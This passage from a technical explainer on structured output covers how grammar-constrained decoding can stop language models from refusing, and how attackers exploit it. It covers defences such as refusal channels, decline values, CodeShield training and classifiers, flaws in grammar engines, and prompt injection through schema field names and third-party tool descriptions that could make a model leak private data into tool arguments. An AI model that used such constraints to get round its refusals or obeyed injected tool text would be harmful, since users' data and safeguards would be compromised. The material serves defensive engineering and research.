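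The added risk is therefore mainly in hosted services, where the provider controls the model and the caller normally controls only the prompt. A feature that accepts the caller's schema or grammar also gives the caller some control over decoding. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* names OpenAI and Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, as providers that accept grammars from users. The same risk applies when a company runs an open model for its own customers, who can't retrain the model but may be able to influence the format of its output.

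Even for a hosted model, the added risk depends on what else the caller can control. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic let callers write the start of Claude's reply, so they already had some influence over it. The argument about open weights also doesn't apply to the failures in Usman's tests that involved no attacker. A company that runs its own model can still get invented answers from a badly designed form.

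The harm also depends on what the format lets the model write. If a mask limits the output to one of four letters, the model can't refuse, but it can't write detailed instructions either. The letter can still cause harm if a program acts on it, for example by approving a payment. A long free-text field can hold either detailed harmful content or a refusal.

Another reason for caution is that language models judged most of the answers. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, one of the models they tested. They asked it to judge each answer with three differently worded prompts and settled disagreements themselves. In a sample of 300 answers, its verdicts matched human reviewers' verdicts on 96.0%. Errors of that size can't explain DeepSeek's rise of 72 points, but they could explain GPT-5's rise from 0.3% to 1.7% on the Chinese questions, a difference of four answers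 out of 300.

A bigger problem is what the judges counted as harmful. Chen and colleagues' rules exclude answers that give only an option's letter. Yet when they told GPT-4o to give its choice without an explanation, its rate of harmful answers hardly changed, from 31.0% to 30.0%. Either the model wrote more than a letter, or the judges counted letters alone. Chen and colleagues' stricter measure, for detailed harmful content, averaged about 52% in both languages when the prompt asked for a choice and an explanation. But for that measure, the judge was also told to accept a logical reason for choosing a harmful option, which may be much less useful to a criminal than a working procedure.

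The questions also vary in seriousness. One published example, with the details removed, appears to be about how to avoid paying a promised incentive. Chen and colleagues don't plan to release the full set, which limits misuse but makes it harder for others to check how serious the harmful answers were.

Finally, constrained decoding works differently across models and services. In Usman's masking test, a small Gemma model returned nothing in 35 of 40 trials. It returned nothing even on posts with enough evidence for an answer, so the cause was probably an incompatibility between the model and the grammar, not a refusal. A test that counted empty replies as safe would have given that system a good score. Services also differ in when they apply the mask and whether they let a refusal bypass the schema, so a harmful-response rate measured on one service may not hold for another that runs the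 same model.

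## How can a refusal be kept possible under a constraint?

A provider can keep refusals possible by letting them bypass the schema, and a developer can add a value to the schema that the model can use to decline. Neither method helps if an attacker controls both the schema and the decoding software. The model then has to produce harmless answers in the required format, and in one study researchers trained three small models to do this for code. Providers can also run classifiers, which are separate models that look for harmful content and block it in any format.

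### A separate channel for refusals

When OpenAI launched schema enforcement in 2024, it added a field called "refusal" to its responses. If the model declines, the text of the refusal goes into this field and there is no JSON answer. The main part of OpenAI's example looks like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "role": "assistant",
    "refusal": "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request."
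  },
  "finish_reason": "stop"
}
```

The finish reason records why generation ended. Here it is "stop", the same value as for a completed answer, so a program that checks only the finish reason will look for JSON that doesn't exist.

A decoder that enforced only the developer's schema could never produce this refusal. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how its decoder lets refusals through, but a simple design would add a second branch to the grammar:

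```text
output  →  record | refusal
```

At the first step, the mask then allows both the opening bracket of the record and the first token of a refusal. A model that refuses a request 98% of the time in chat could still refuse it about 98% of the time, because the mask no longer blocks the refusal's first token.

The refusal branch has to be narrow. If it accepted any text, the model could also use it for ordinary prose, such as "Here is the contact you asked for", and the output would no longer be guaranteed to follow the format. Requiring the branch to start with a fixed phrase or a special marker solves this, but the model must be likely to produce that opening. If it normally refuses with "I'm sorry" and the branch starts with a marker it has rarely seen, it will probably write the record instead. The provider therefore has to train the model to use the marker.

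A refusal branch at the start also can't help a model that begins a record and only later reaches harmful content. Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, which makes this limitation less important. Allowing later refusals would require exits at other points in the grammar or a separate program to interrupt the output.

Anthropic documents a similar exception, in which a refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response has the stop reason "refusal" and may not match the schema. But Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* uses that stop reason for refusals by classifiers, and describes refusals by the model itself as ordinary text. The two pages don't make clear how the model can write a refusal while the mask is applied, so a developer should check the stop reason and validate the output.

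Google's filters can block either the prompt or the answer, and Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* explains how to tell which. A block by these filters doesn't show whether Gemini itself can leave a schema to refuse. The table lists the signals a program has to recognise.

| Event | Signal | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model declines | Text in the refusal field | No JSON answer |
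| OpenAI: content filter stops the output | Finish reason "content_filter" | JSON may be incomplete |
| Anthropic: refusal | Stop reason "refusal" | May not match the schema |
| Google Cloud: filter blocks the prompt | Reason in the prompt feedback | No answer at all |
| Google Cloud: filter blocks the response | Finish reason | Content missing |

### What the developer's code has to do

A refusal channel works only if the program checks it before reading the answer. Without that check, a program that retries whenever parsing fails would resend a refused request, and Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse again. Anthropic also charges for the tokens generated in each refused response.

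Ordinary monitoring can miss refusals too. Anthropic returns them with status code 200, which normally means success, and a refused request in a batch counts as "succeeded". A service could therefore refuse a growing share of its customers' requests while its error rate stayed at zero. Anthropic advises developers to track refusals separately.

It also recommends retrying refused requests on another Claude model. This is useful if the refusal was a mistake, but if a program falls back to a model from a different source, that model may answer the refused request if it has weaker safety training or runs under a mask with no refusal branch.

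In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, developers also discussed refusals that left the `refusal` field empty, although one eventually saw it filled in a request with a strict schema. These reports are anecdotal and concern models from 2024, but a developer should still test how the program handles a refusal. A simulated response is enough for most of this testing and avoids sending harmful requests that could put the account at risk.

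The channel also covers only safety refusals. In *Instruct refusal when Using model response format*, a developer extracting ticket details from images asked OpenAI to let the model refuse for other reasons, such as an image with nothing to see in it. Reading such an image is harmless, so safety training gives the model no reason to refuse, and the schema needs a value for this case.

### A value for declining in the schema

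The simplest value that lets a model decline to fill a field is null. Google Cloud's *Structured output* gives the example of a weather report with no wind speed for Tuesday or Wednesday, where the sample output has null for both days. The report also lacks humidity for three days, but that field is optional, so the output omits it for those days. Google says that allowing null helps reduce hallucinations, but gives no measurements.

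OpenAI requires every field to be present, so a developer has to allow null explicitly to make a value optional. OpenAI recommends using the prompt to tell the model what to return when the input doesn't fit the task. Google's service lets developers put this instruction in a field's description, which the model receives along with the schema.

Null works well for a single missing fact but less well for declining a whole request. In Usman's test with a mask, small models used the value for insufficient evidence in one field after inventing the contents of the others. A separate branch for declining prevents this combination. OpenAI doesn't allow a choice between alternatives at the top level of a schema, so the branch has to go inside a field:

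```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "total": { "type": "number" } },
          "required": ["total"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "declined_because": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["no total given", "not an invoice", "unsafe request"]
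            }
          },
          "required": ["declined_because"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

After the model opens the inner object, the mask allows either "total" or "declined_because" as the field name. If the model picks "declined_because", it can no longer give a total, and the program gets a reason it can act on. But an all-or-nothing branch would discard a whole record with one missing value, so larger schemas may also need to allow null for individual fields.

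The order of the fields determines when the model decides whether to decline. OpenAI generates fields in the order of the schema. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional field for declining would come after the model had filled in the required values. Google lets developers set the order. Putting the field for declining first prevents the model from inventing values before it decides, but gives it no chance to reason about the input.

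A reasoning field before the decision could help, but Anthropic warns that asking for step-by-step reasoning in a field may trigger a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. Developers can also turn on thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons before it answers. Anthropic doesn't apply the grammar to that reasoning.

Decline values make the grammar more complex. Anthropic allows at most 16 fields with alternative types in a request, including nullable fields, and at most 24 optional fields. An invoice schema with 20 nullable fields would therefore be rejected. Both limits apply to all the strict schemas in a request combined. Adding "not stated" to an existing list of values avoids the first limit because the field still has only one type, text. A single branch for declining the whole request uses only one of the 16.

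The program must also recognise the value that signals a refusal. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values from a list, so "Not stated" could come back as "Not Stated". Code that checks for an exact match would then treat a declined answer as data.

These values seem to help mainly when the model is already inclined to decline, as GPT-5.5 was in Usman's test and most models were in Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice test. The five small models that Usman tested under a mask were not inclined to decline, and the extra value didn't help them. A developer should therefore test the schema both on inputs that have no answer and on inputs that do, since a model can also decline when it should have answered.

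An attacker who writes the schema can leave out the decline value, so the protection then has to come from the provider or the model.

### Training harmless answers in the required format

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* proposes a defence called CodeShield, which trains a model to refuse in words when it can and to write harmless code when the grammar permits only code. This harmless code, which the researchers call "honeypot code", consists of ordinary snippets chosen at random from a public collection, so it is unrelated to the harmful request.

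The random choice is meant to make the behaviour hard to remove, because a model that has learned many kinds of harmless code doesn't depend on any single one. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini already often wrote a harmless placeholder under a code grammar, but it always had the same form. When the grammar excluded that form, GPT-5's harmful-response rate on one benchmark rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

CodeShield uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that shows the model pairs of answers and makes one more likely relative to the other. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, it minimises this loss:

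loss = −log σ( s(a) − s(b) ), where s(y) = β · log( P_new(y) / P_old(y) )

P_old(y) is the probability of answer y before training, P_new(y) is its probability under the model being trained, and the constant β sets the strength of the effect. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of a relative to b.

The pairs teach the model this order of preference:

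refusal in words > honeypot code > harmful code

The first preference makes the model refuse when there is no grammar. A code grammar gives refusals zero probability, so the output then depends on the second preference.

The researchers began with 744 harmful coding requests from an existing safety dataset and used another model to expand them to 2,000. They matched each request with one refusal, one harmful answer and five honeypot snippets, which produced 20,000 preference pairs. They also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve their programming ability.

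### Why refusal training alone falls short

The study compares CodeShield with training that uses only refusals as the preferred answers and harmful code as the rejected ones. The researchers used the same requests and training settings for both, and tested three models on two sets of 182 and 320 harmful coding requests. The table shows the average harmful-response rates.

| Model | Decoding | Original model | Refusal-only training | CodeShield |
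|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | No grammar | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code grammar | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No grammar | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code grammar | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | No grammar | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Code grammar | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

The results for refusal-only training are the most important because they distinguish a lack of safety training from the wrong kind. Without a grammar, this training cuts Qwen2.5-Coder's rate of harmful answers from 28.4% to 5.4%, so a developer who tested only in chat would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Under the grammar, the same model still gives harmful answers 77.4% of the time.

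The formula explains how this can happen. Refusal-only training can reduce its loss by making refusals more likely, a gain that the mask discards, but also by making harmful code less likely, which does help under a grammar. This probably explains why refusal-only training lowered the constrained rate by 39 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 points for LLaMA3-8B, but by only 6 points for Qwen2.5-Coder. More refusal training can therefore help under a constraint, but its effect is unreliable.

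CodeShield brought all three models below 8% under the grammar, but Qwen2.5-7B's rate without a grammar was still 22.6%. The harmful answers in CodeShield's training data all came from constrained decoding, so the model may not have learned to avoid harmful answers that mix code with explanation.

### Costs and limits of CodeShield

The training can make a model worse at programming. The table shows the share of ordinary coding problems that each model solved on the first attempt, averaged over two benchmarks.

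| Model | Original | Refusal-only training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 44.9% | 51.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 53.7% | 45.2% | 46.9% |

LLaMA3-8B lost almost 7 points, which is a large drop for a coding assistant. It lost slightly more with refusal-only training, so the honeypot code probably didn't cause the loss. Qwen2.5-7B improved, perhaps because of the extra coding tasks. Those tasks may also hide some of the harm that the safety training did to the other two models.

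The study doesn't report how often a trained model gives honeypot code in response to a harmless request. Such mistakes would be harder to notice than mistaken refusals, because someone who receives valid but irrelevant code may assume that the model misunderstood. Security professionals would be the most likely to encounter these mistakes, since their legitimate requests often resemble harmful ones.

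A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human reviewers on 87 of 100 sampled responses. Errors at that rate can't explain the difference between 77.4% and 5.6%, but they could partly explain the one between 5.4% and 2.1%. On a stricter measure of whether the code did what the request asked, Qwen2.5-Coder's rate under the grammar was 54.1% originally, 45.0% after refusal-only training and 2.8% after CodeShield.

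CodeShield held up fairly well against an attacker who knew about the defence, although three of the six rates rose by about 5 points and the highest reached 12.6%. The researchers call the increase small, which is fair compared with the original models' rates but less so compared with CodeShield's own rates of 3% to 10%.

All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study covers only code. A model that has learned to write harmless code may not give harmless values in a JSON record, so each kind of format may need its own training examples. Training can't help when a format allows no harmless value.

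### Classifiers that read the output

A classifier reads the text as a separate program, so it still works when a mask on the model's tokens prevents the model from refusing. Anthropic has run classifiers on streamed responses since Claude 4. When one detects a violation of Anthropic's policies, it stops the response partway through, and the calling program receives a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation.

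Google also filters responses. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, some filters are always on, including those for child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information, and developers can configure others. When a filter blocks a streamed response, Google Cloud leaves the content field empty and sets the finish reason to "SAFETY".

Stopping an answer halfway causes a problem for programs that use it as it arrives. OpenAI lets programs process the arguments of a function call while the model is still generating them, so a program may act on the first argument before a filter stops the rest. For actions with real consequences, the program should wait for the complete call and check why generation ended.

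Structured output can also make harmful content harder for a classifier to detect. A harmful essay is recognisable on its own, but an answer such as "B" or "true" is harmful only in the context of the request, so the classifier needs the request as well as the output. It should also check the whole record together, because harmful content split across several fields may look harmless in each one.

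False alarms are the main drawback for ordinary users. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these but also stops 1% of harmless requests. It would stop 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten of the stopped requests would be harmful. For an agent that makes 50 calls, a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 39% of harmless tasks, and a 0.1% rate would interrupt about 5%.

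These rates are invented for illustration, and Anthropic's page on streaming refusals gives no false-alarm rate or delay for its classifiers. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* rules out such filters as a defence partly because they add delay, but it doesn't measure the delay. Anthropic keeps its streaming classifiers on for every request, so at least one major provider considers the drawbacks acceptable. A streaming classifier can also run while the model is generating, whereas one that waits for the complete answer adds its full running time at the end.

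### Checking the prompt and schema together

A provider can also check for harmful requests before generation starts. Many filters read only the prompt and would miss harmful content in the schema. Checking the schema as well catches some of these cases, but *When Grammar Guides the Attack* reports that a harmful request split between the prompt and the schema can pass separate checks on each. The remedy is a single check that reads both together, as the model does.

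A joint check takes more computation than a check of the schema alone. The provider could check a schema once and store the result with the compiled grammar, which Anthropic keeps for 24 hours after its last use. A joint check has to run again for every new prompt, and schemas can be long. OpenAI allows up to 120,000 characters of names and fixed values in one schema.

Even a joint check relies on predicting what the model will write, while an output check is applied to the actual text, wherever the harmful part came from. The two work best together because the joint check can stop an obviously harmful request before the provider uses computing power on it, and the output check can catch what the joint check missed. It is unknown how much this combination would reduce harmful answers or how many harmless schemas it would reject.

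### Which defences work when the user runs the model?

The value of each defence depends on who controls the decoding software. The table compares three situations: an honest user fills in a badly designed form, an attacker sends a schema to a hosted model, and an attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

| Defence | Honest user, poor form | Attacker, hosted model | Attacker runs the model |
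|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal channel | Helps with safety refusals only | Helps if it covers the interface used | Attacker can remove it |
| Decline value in the schema | Helps most | Attacker can leave it out | Attacker can leave it out |
| Training in the constrained format | Untested for missing information | Helps | Helps until the attacker retrains the model |
| Output classifier | Rarely detects invented values | Helps | Attacker can leave it out |
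| Joint check of prompt and schema | Little effect | Helps | Attacker can leave it out |

Training is the only one of these defences that stays with the model when someone downloads it. It helps against people who use the model unmodified, but it won't stop a determined attacker, because Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on 100 examples.

For hosted models, the provider can combine all the defences, but each has to cover every way of constraining the output. OpenAI's refusal field, for example, is part of its JSON features. In the CodeShield study, GPT-5's harmful-response rate on one benchmark still rose from 32.1% to 55.5% when OpenAI's service enforced a code grammar. The study didn't examine the refusal field, but the result suggests that a safeguard for one type of constraint may not work for another.

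A company that serves an open-weight model to its own customers is in the same position as a provider, but may have to build these protections itself. It can add a refusal branch to every schema its customers submit, so that they can't leave it out, and check the output before returning it. The refusal branch will be of little use unless the company tests that the model uses it.

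## What can go wrong when the schema comes from an untrusted source?

An untrusted schema can affect the server that compiles it and the model that reads it. Flaws in grammar engines have let callers crash or stall servers, although developers have released fixes for all ten flaws described below. A schema's wording can also change what a model writes, because field names become part of the text the model continues.

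### Published flaws in grammar engines

A server that accepts schemas from its callers must compile text that a stranger may have written. The engine that compiles it is a parser, and attackers have long exploited parsers for images, documents and web pages. Security databases use the same CVE number to identify a given published flaw. Most entries also include a severity score from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale, and versions 3 and 4 of the scale are both in use.

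Several of the flaws concern vLLM, open-source software for running models on a server. vLLM can use XGrammar, Outlines or other engines to enforce a format.

| Published | CVE number | Software | Cause | Effect | Severity (CVSS version) | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2025-29770 | vLLM with Outlines | Unlimited cache on disk | Disk fills up | 6.5 (v3) | vLLM 0.8.0 |
| April 2025 | 2025-32381 | XGrammar | Unlimited cache in memory | Memory fills up | 6.5 (v3) | XGrammar 0.1.18 |
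| May 2025 | 2025-48942, 2025-48943 | vLLM | Invalid schema or regular expression | Server crashes | 6.5 each (v3) | vLLM 0.9.0 |
| August 2025 | 2025-57809 | XGrammar | Endless recursion | Server crashes | 7.5 (v3), 7.7 (v4) | XGrammar 0.1.21 |
| September 2025 | 2025-58446 | XGrammar | Slow processing of large grammars | Delays of minutes | 6.9 (v4) | XGrammar 0.1.24 |
| February 2026 | 2026-2069 | llama.cpp | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | 3.3 (v3), 4.8 (v4) | Patch 18993 |
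| March 2026 | 2026-25048 | XGrammar | Nested grammar syntax | Program crashes | 8.7 (v4) | XGrammar 0.1.32 |
| July 2026 | 2026-55574 | vLLM with XGrammar or Outlines | No time limit on regular expressions | Worker hangs | 8.7 (v4) | vLLM 0.24.0 |
| August 2026 | 2026-73556 | vLLM with lm-format-enforcer | No time limit on regular expressions | Engine stalls | 5.3 (v3) | vLLM 0.26.0 |

Nearly all of these flaws threaten a service's availability rather than its data. The exception may be llama.cpp's buffer overflow, in which the program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. *CVE-2026-2069* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), warns that someone has published working attack code, but an attacker needs local access to the machine.

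### Caches without a limit

Outlines could store compiled grammars on disk for reuse, and vLLM always used that cache. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-29770*, each request with a new schema added an entry, so the disk could run out of space. Choosing a different default engine didn't prevent this, because callers could still select Outlines for individual requests. Corgea's *vLLM denial of service via outlines unbounded cache on disk* reproduces an advisory in which vLLM's developers concluded that the cache should be off unless an administrator turns it on.

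XGrammar had the same problem in memory, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32381* (2025) explains. The engine requires its cache, so the developers added a size limit, according to Kodem's *CVE-2025-32381*. XGrammar is also vLLM's default engine, so an administrator who had never chosen it could still be running the flawed version. Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache* reproduces a separate warning for vLLM users.

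A cache with no size limit can also run out of memory without an attacker. The masks that Dong and colleagues stored for a general JSON grammar took 0.46 MB. If every schema needed that much, 100,000 different schemas would take about 46 GB, and an application that created a new schema every second would reach that total in about 28 hours.

### Recursion and slow grammars

A grammar for nested data needs rules that refer to themselves. If an engine follows these references endlessly without advancing through the text, each step uses more of the call stack, the memory that tracks unfinished function calls, until the operating system stops the program. XGrammar had a flaw of this kind, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57809* (2025) lists version 0.1.21 as the fix.

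Red Hat's *CVE-2025-57809* rates the flaw as Important because a remote attacker without an account can reliably stop the service with one grammar. Red Hat, an open-source software vendor, offered no workaround that met its standards, so updating was the only practical remedy. XGrammar's developers later fixed another crash, involving several levels of nesting, in version 0.1.32, according to *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

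An update can also introduce a new flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-58446 Detail* (2025) attributes very slow processing of grammars longer than 100,000 characters to an optimiser that XGrammar added in version 0.1.23. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) instead lists the Earley parser as the suspected cause and notes that version 0.1.16 handled the same test without trouble. Either way, a team that installed 0.1.23 to get the recursion fix would have replaced a crash with a delay of minutes. Teams should therefore test preparation time as well as correctness when they update an engine.

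### Regular expressions and invalid input

Even a short regular expression can require a lot of computation. An engine usually converts it into a finite-state machine, often starting with one that can be in several states at once. Converting that into a machine that is always in exactly one state may require a separate state for every combination of the original states. For n original states, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for n = 30.

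Most regular expressions stay far below this limit, but an engine that accepts any expression has to handle the exceptions. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-55574*, vLLM set no time limit on compiling regular expressions, so one request could hang a worker process indefinitely. With Outlines, vLLM rejected some unsupported features before compiling but didn't estimate how much work the remaining expressions would take.

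vLLM 0.24.0 fixed this for XGrammar and Outlines but not for lm-format-enforcer, another engine that vLLM supports. NVD's *CVE-2026-73556 Detail* (2026) describes the remaining flaw, which vLLM's developers fixed in version 0.26.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) calls it a "missed sibling" of the earlier one. It appeared 38 days later, so attackers had more than five weeks to notice the fix and look for the same weakness in the remaining engine. Checking every request before passing it to any engine would make such omissions less likely.

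In vLLM versions from 0.8.0 up to 0.9.0, an invalid schema crashed the server, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48942* (2025). NVD's *CVE-2025-48943 Detail* describes the same problem with invalid regular expressions. A developer could have interrupted the service for every other user just by making a typing error. The server should have rejected the request with an error message instead.

### Comparing the severity scores

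The scores in the table don't rank the flaws reliably. OSV's *CVE-2025-29770* (2025) gives the disk-cache flaw 6.5 on the assumption that the attacker has an account, while XGrammar's recursion flaw gets 7.5 on the assumption that the attacker doesn't need one. The loss of service is rated severe for both, so the cache flaw would also score 7.5 on a server open to anyone.

The two vulnerabilities from missing time limits have different severity scores, although their causes are almost identical. OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) has a score of 8.7 on version 4 of the scale, with the loss of availability rated high. The other has a score of 5.3 on version 3, with the loss rated low.

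Severity ratings also depend on what the rater counts as the system. Red Hat rated the crash caused by an invalid schema only Moderate because the operating system keeps running (*CVE-2025-48942*). It rated the recursion crash Important for its effect on availability, yet both crashes stop the service. When deciding what to update first, it helps to consider who can submit schemas and how many users share the server, along with the score.

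### When callers supply code

A more serious flaw affected SGLang, another open-source program for serving models. SGLang has an option that lets callers supply their own logit processor, code that changes the token scores before sampling. Constrained decoding works at the same point, but this option accepts a program instead of a schema, which only describes a format.

With this option on, SGLang's software for generating images and other media loaded Python objects from callers without checking them. Loading such an object can run code hidden in it, so a stranger could run programs on the server, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026). The flaw shows why a service should accept schemas rather than code when a schema is enough, although it wasn't in a grammar engine.

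CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates security reports, said on 18 May that no patch was available and that SGLang's maintainers hadn't replied (*SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability*, 2026). Administrators can leave the option for custom processors off if they don't need it. Anyone who turns it on should accept processors only from people they would trust to run programs on the server.

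### How to protect the server

The simplest protection is not to compile schemas from untrusted sources. An application that needs only a few formats can store them on the server and let callers choose one by name. If callers must supply their own schemas, the server needs several kinds of limits because each addresses a different cause of failure.

- **Size limits** reject very long schemas before compilation starts. They wouldn't stop a short regular expression that expands into a huge machine. A limit as high as OpenAI's 120,000 characters for names and fixed values could also let through grammars of the size that slowed XGrammar 0.1.23.
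- **Depth limits** restrict how many levels a schema may nest. A rule that refers to itself can be short and shallow but still cause endless recursion, so the engine also has to count its own steps while it parses.
- **Time limits** stop a compilation that takes too long, whatever the cause. The server has to end the work as well as stop waiting for it, because an abandoned compilation can keep a processor core busy.
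- **Cache limits** remove old grammars when the cache is full. One customer could still push out everyone else's grammars by sending many different schemas, so a shared service may need a separate limit for each customer.
- **Isolation** runs the compiler in its own process with limited memory. If the compiler crashes, the server can reject that request and continue to serve the others.

Isolating only the compiler doesn't fully protect the server, because some engines postpone much of their work until generation. XGrammar's recursion flaw, for example, was in the code that follows the grammar during parsing. The server therefore also needs time limits during generation and a way to restart quickly after a crash.

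The right time limit for preparing a schema depends on the engine. XGrammar-2 needs a few milliseconds on average, so a one-second limit should rarely affect honest users. The same limit would block most legitimate work with PSC, which needs about half a minute or more. Engines this slow are better suited to schemas the operator compiles in advance.

Operators also need to limit the number of compilations. Brach and colleagues encountered a limit of 20 a minute with Claude. If each compilation can run for two seconds, an account with that limit can use 40 seconds of processor time every minute. A few dozen such accounts could keep a large server busy while staying within both limits. An operator can lower either limit or charge for compilation time.

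### Field names as instructions

The wording of a schema can influence the model even when the engine enforces the schema correctly. Many services copy the schema into the prompt, including its field names and descriptions. Field names also enter the model's context during generation, because the mask makes the model write each required name before its value. A field name can therefore act as an instruction even if it never appears in the prompt. Descriptions aren't part of the output, so they can influence the model only through the prompt.

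Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, measured this effect in seven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and from the harder MATH500. XGrammar enforced a schema with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer.

Le changed only the name of the reasoning field. The neutral name was "steps", and the other was "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Le put the longer name in the schema the engine enforced, in the copy of the schema in the prompt, or in both. The model always chose the most likely allowed token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

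| Model | Neutral name | Instruction in enforced schema | Instruction in prompt | Instruction in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06 | 79.38 | 77.63 | 73.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27 | 89.08 | 84.15 | 88.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38 | 69.83 | 77.03 | 76.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.57 | 89.76 | 88.93 | 91.13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.40 | 15.39 | 13.65 | 23.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.50 | 48.45 | 63.46 | 68.46 |
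| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.53 | 76.35 | 82.18 | 82.79 |

Changing the name only in the enforced schema raised accuracy by up to 7.81 points and lowered it by up to 12.05. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero for all seven models. The direction of the change is hard to predict, since the same words helped the smallest Llama model and harmed the other two Llama models.

The harm may come from a mismatch between the schema in the prompt and the enforced schema. When only the enforced schema contained the instruction, the prompt still called the field "steps", so the model had to write a name it hadn't been told to expect. With the longer name in both places, all three Llama models did better than with the neutral name. But a mismatch doesn't always reduce accuracy, because every model also did better than with the neutral name when only the prompt contained the instruction.

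On MATH500, five of the seven effects of the enforced name were too small to distinguish from chance. The largest clear effect was a drop from 41.8% to 24.0% for the DeepSeek model. When the prompt also included the instruction, the same model reached 47.4%, which again suggests that the mismatch was the problem.

Le repeated the tests three times with random sampling at a temperature of 0.8. The effects on GSM8K hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B (+7.88 points) and Llama 3.2 3B (−13.62 points), but the DeepSeek model went from a gain of 6.44 points to a loss of 13.44. A developer who tests a field name at one temperature therefore can't assume the result will hold at another.

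Le also derives a condition under which the benefit of a better field name survives masking. Let R(k) be the expected score, between 0 and 1, when the model writes the value after field name k without a mask, with invalid outputs scoring zero. Let D(k) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked and unmasked distributions of that value. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that masking can change the expected score by at most √(D(k)/2). The instruction k₁ therefore still does better than the neutral name k₀ under the mask if:

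R(k₁) − R(k₀) > √(D(k₁)/2) + √(D(k₀)/2)

If the mask removes about 2% of the probability over the whole value for each name, D is about 0.02 and each square root is about 0.1. The formula then guarantees that the advantage survives only if it exceeds 20 percentage points without the mask, though a smaller advantage may survive too. Le didn't measure R or D, so the condition is only a possible explanation for the differences between models.

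The study measured accuracy and did not test attacks. Its instruction suited the task, whereas a hostile one would conflict with the user's wishes and perhaps with the model's safety training. The results show that a field name can change a model's behaviour, but not how often a model would follow a harmful instruction. Le also tested only one instruction and a two-field schema, so larger schemas and other wordings may produce different results.

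Developers can reduce the risk by writing the field names themselves. If a customer wants a column with a particular title, the application can use a neutral name such as "field_1" in the enforced schema and restore the customer's title afterwards. This keeps the customer's words out of the model's own answer. The prompt still has to include them to explain what the column means, but the application can mark them there as data. The model may still follow an instruction in marked text, so a length limit on titles is useful too.

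### Descriptions from third-party tools

Connected tools create a larger version of this problem. A tool's maker supplies its name, its description and the schema for its arguments, and the application usually gives all three to the model so that it can decide when to call the tool. A dishonest maker can put instructions in the description, which is a form of prompt injection. These instructions can influence the model even if it never calls the tool, because the description is in the prompt whenever the tool is available.

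A hostile description in the schema could, for example, lead the model to put private information from the conversation into an argument. Constrained decoding wouldn't prevent this, because private text is still valid in a text field. The input checks that the Model Context Protocol requires protect the tool's server rather than the user. If the tool's maker is the attacker, the server will accept the data.

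An attacker without an account can also reach the grammar engine through a third-party tool, because an application that uses the tool submits its schema for strict enforcement under the application's own account. The server therefore has to apply the same limits to every schema, even one submitted by a trusted customer.

Reviewing a tool once isn't enough, because its server can later send a different description or schema. The application can save a fingerprint, a short code computed from the full text of the reviewed version, and compare it with the current version's fingerprint each time it connects. If the two differ, the application turns the tool off until someone reviews the new version. This catches later changes but not instructions that the first review missed. For a few important tools, developers can write their own descriptions and schemas instead of using the maker's.

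The application should also limit the damage from an instruction that gets through. A weather tool doesn't need to see a customer's emails, so the application can handle weather requests in a separate conversation without them. For actions that send data or spend money, the user should see the call's arguments before approving it, because the tool's name doesn't show what the model is about to send.

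### Which checks apply to which author?

The necessary checks depend on who wrote the schema and what they could gain from it. In the table, a caller is anyone who can send a complete schema to a hosted model. A caller may want to bypass the model's refusals as well as disrupt the server.

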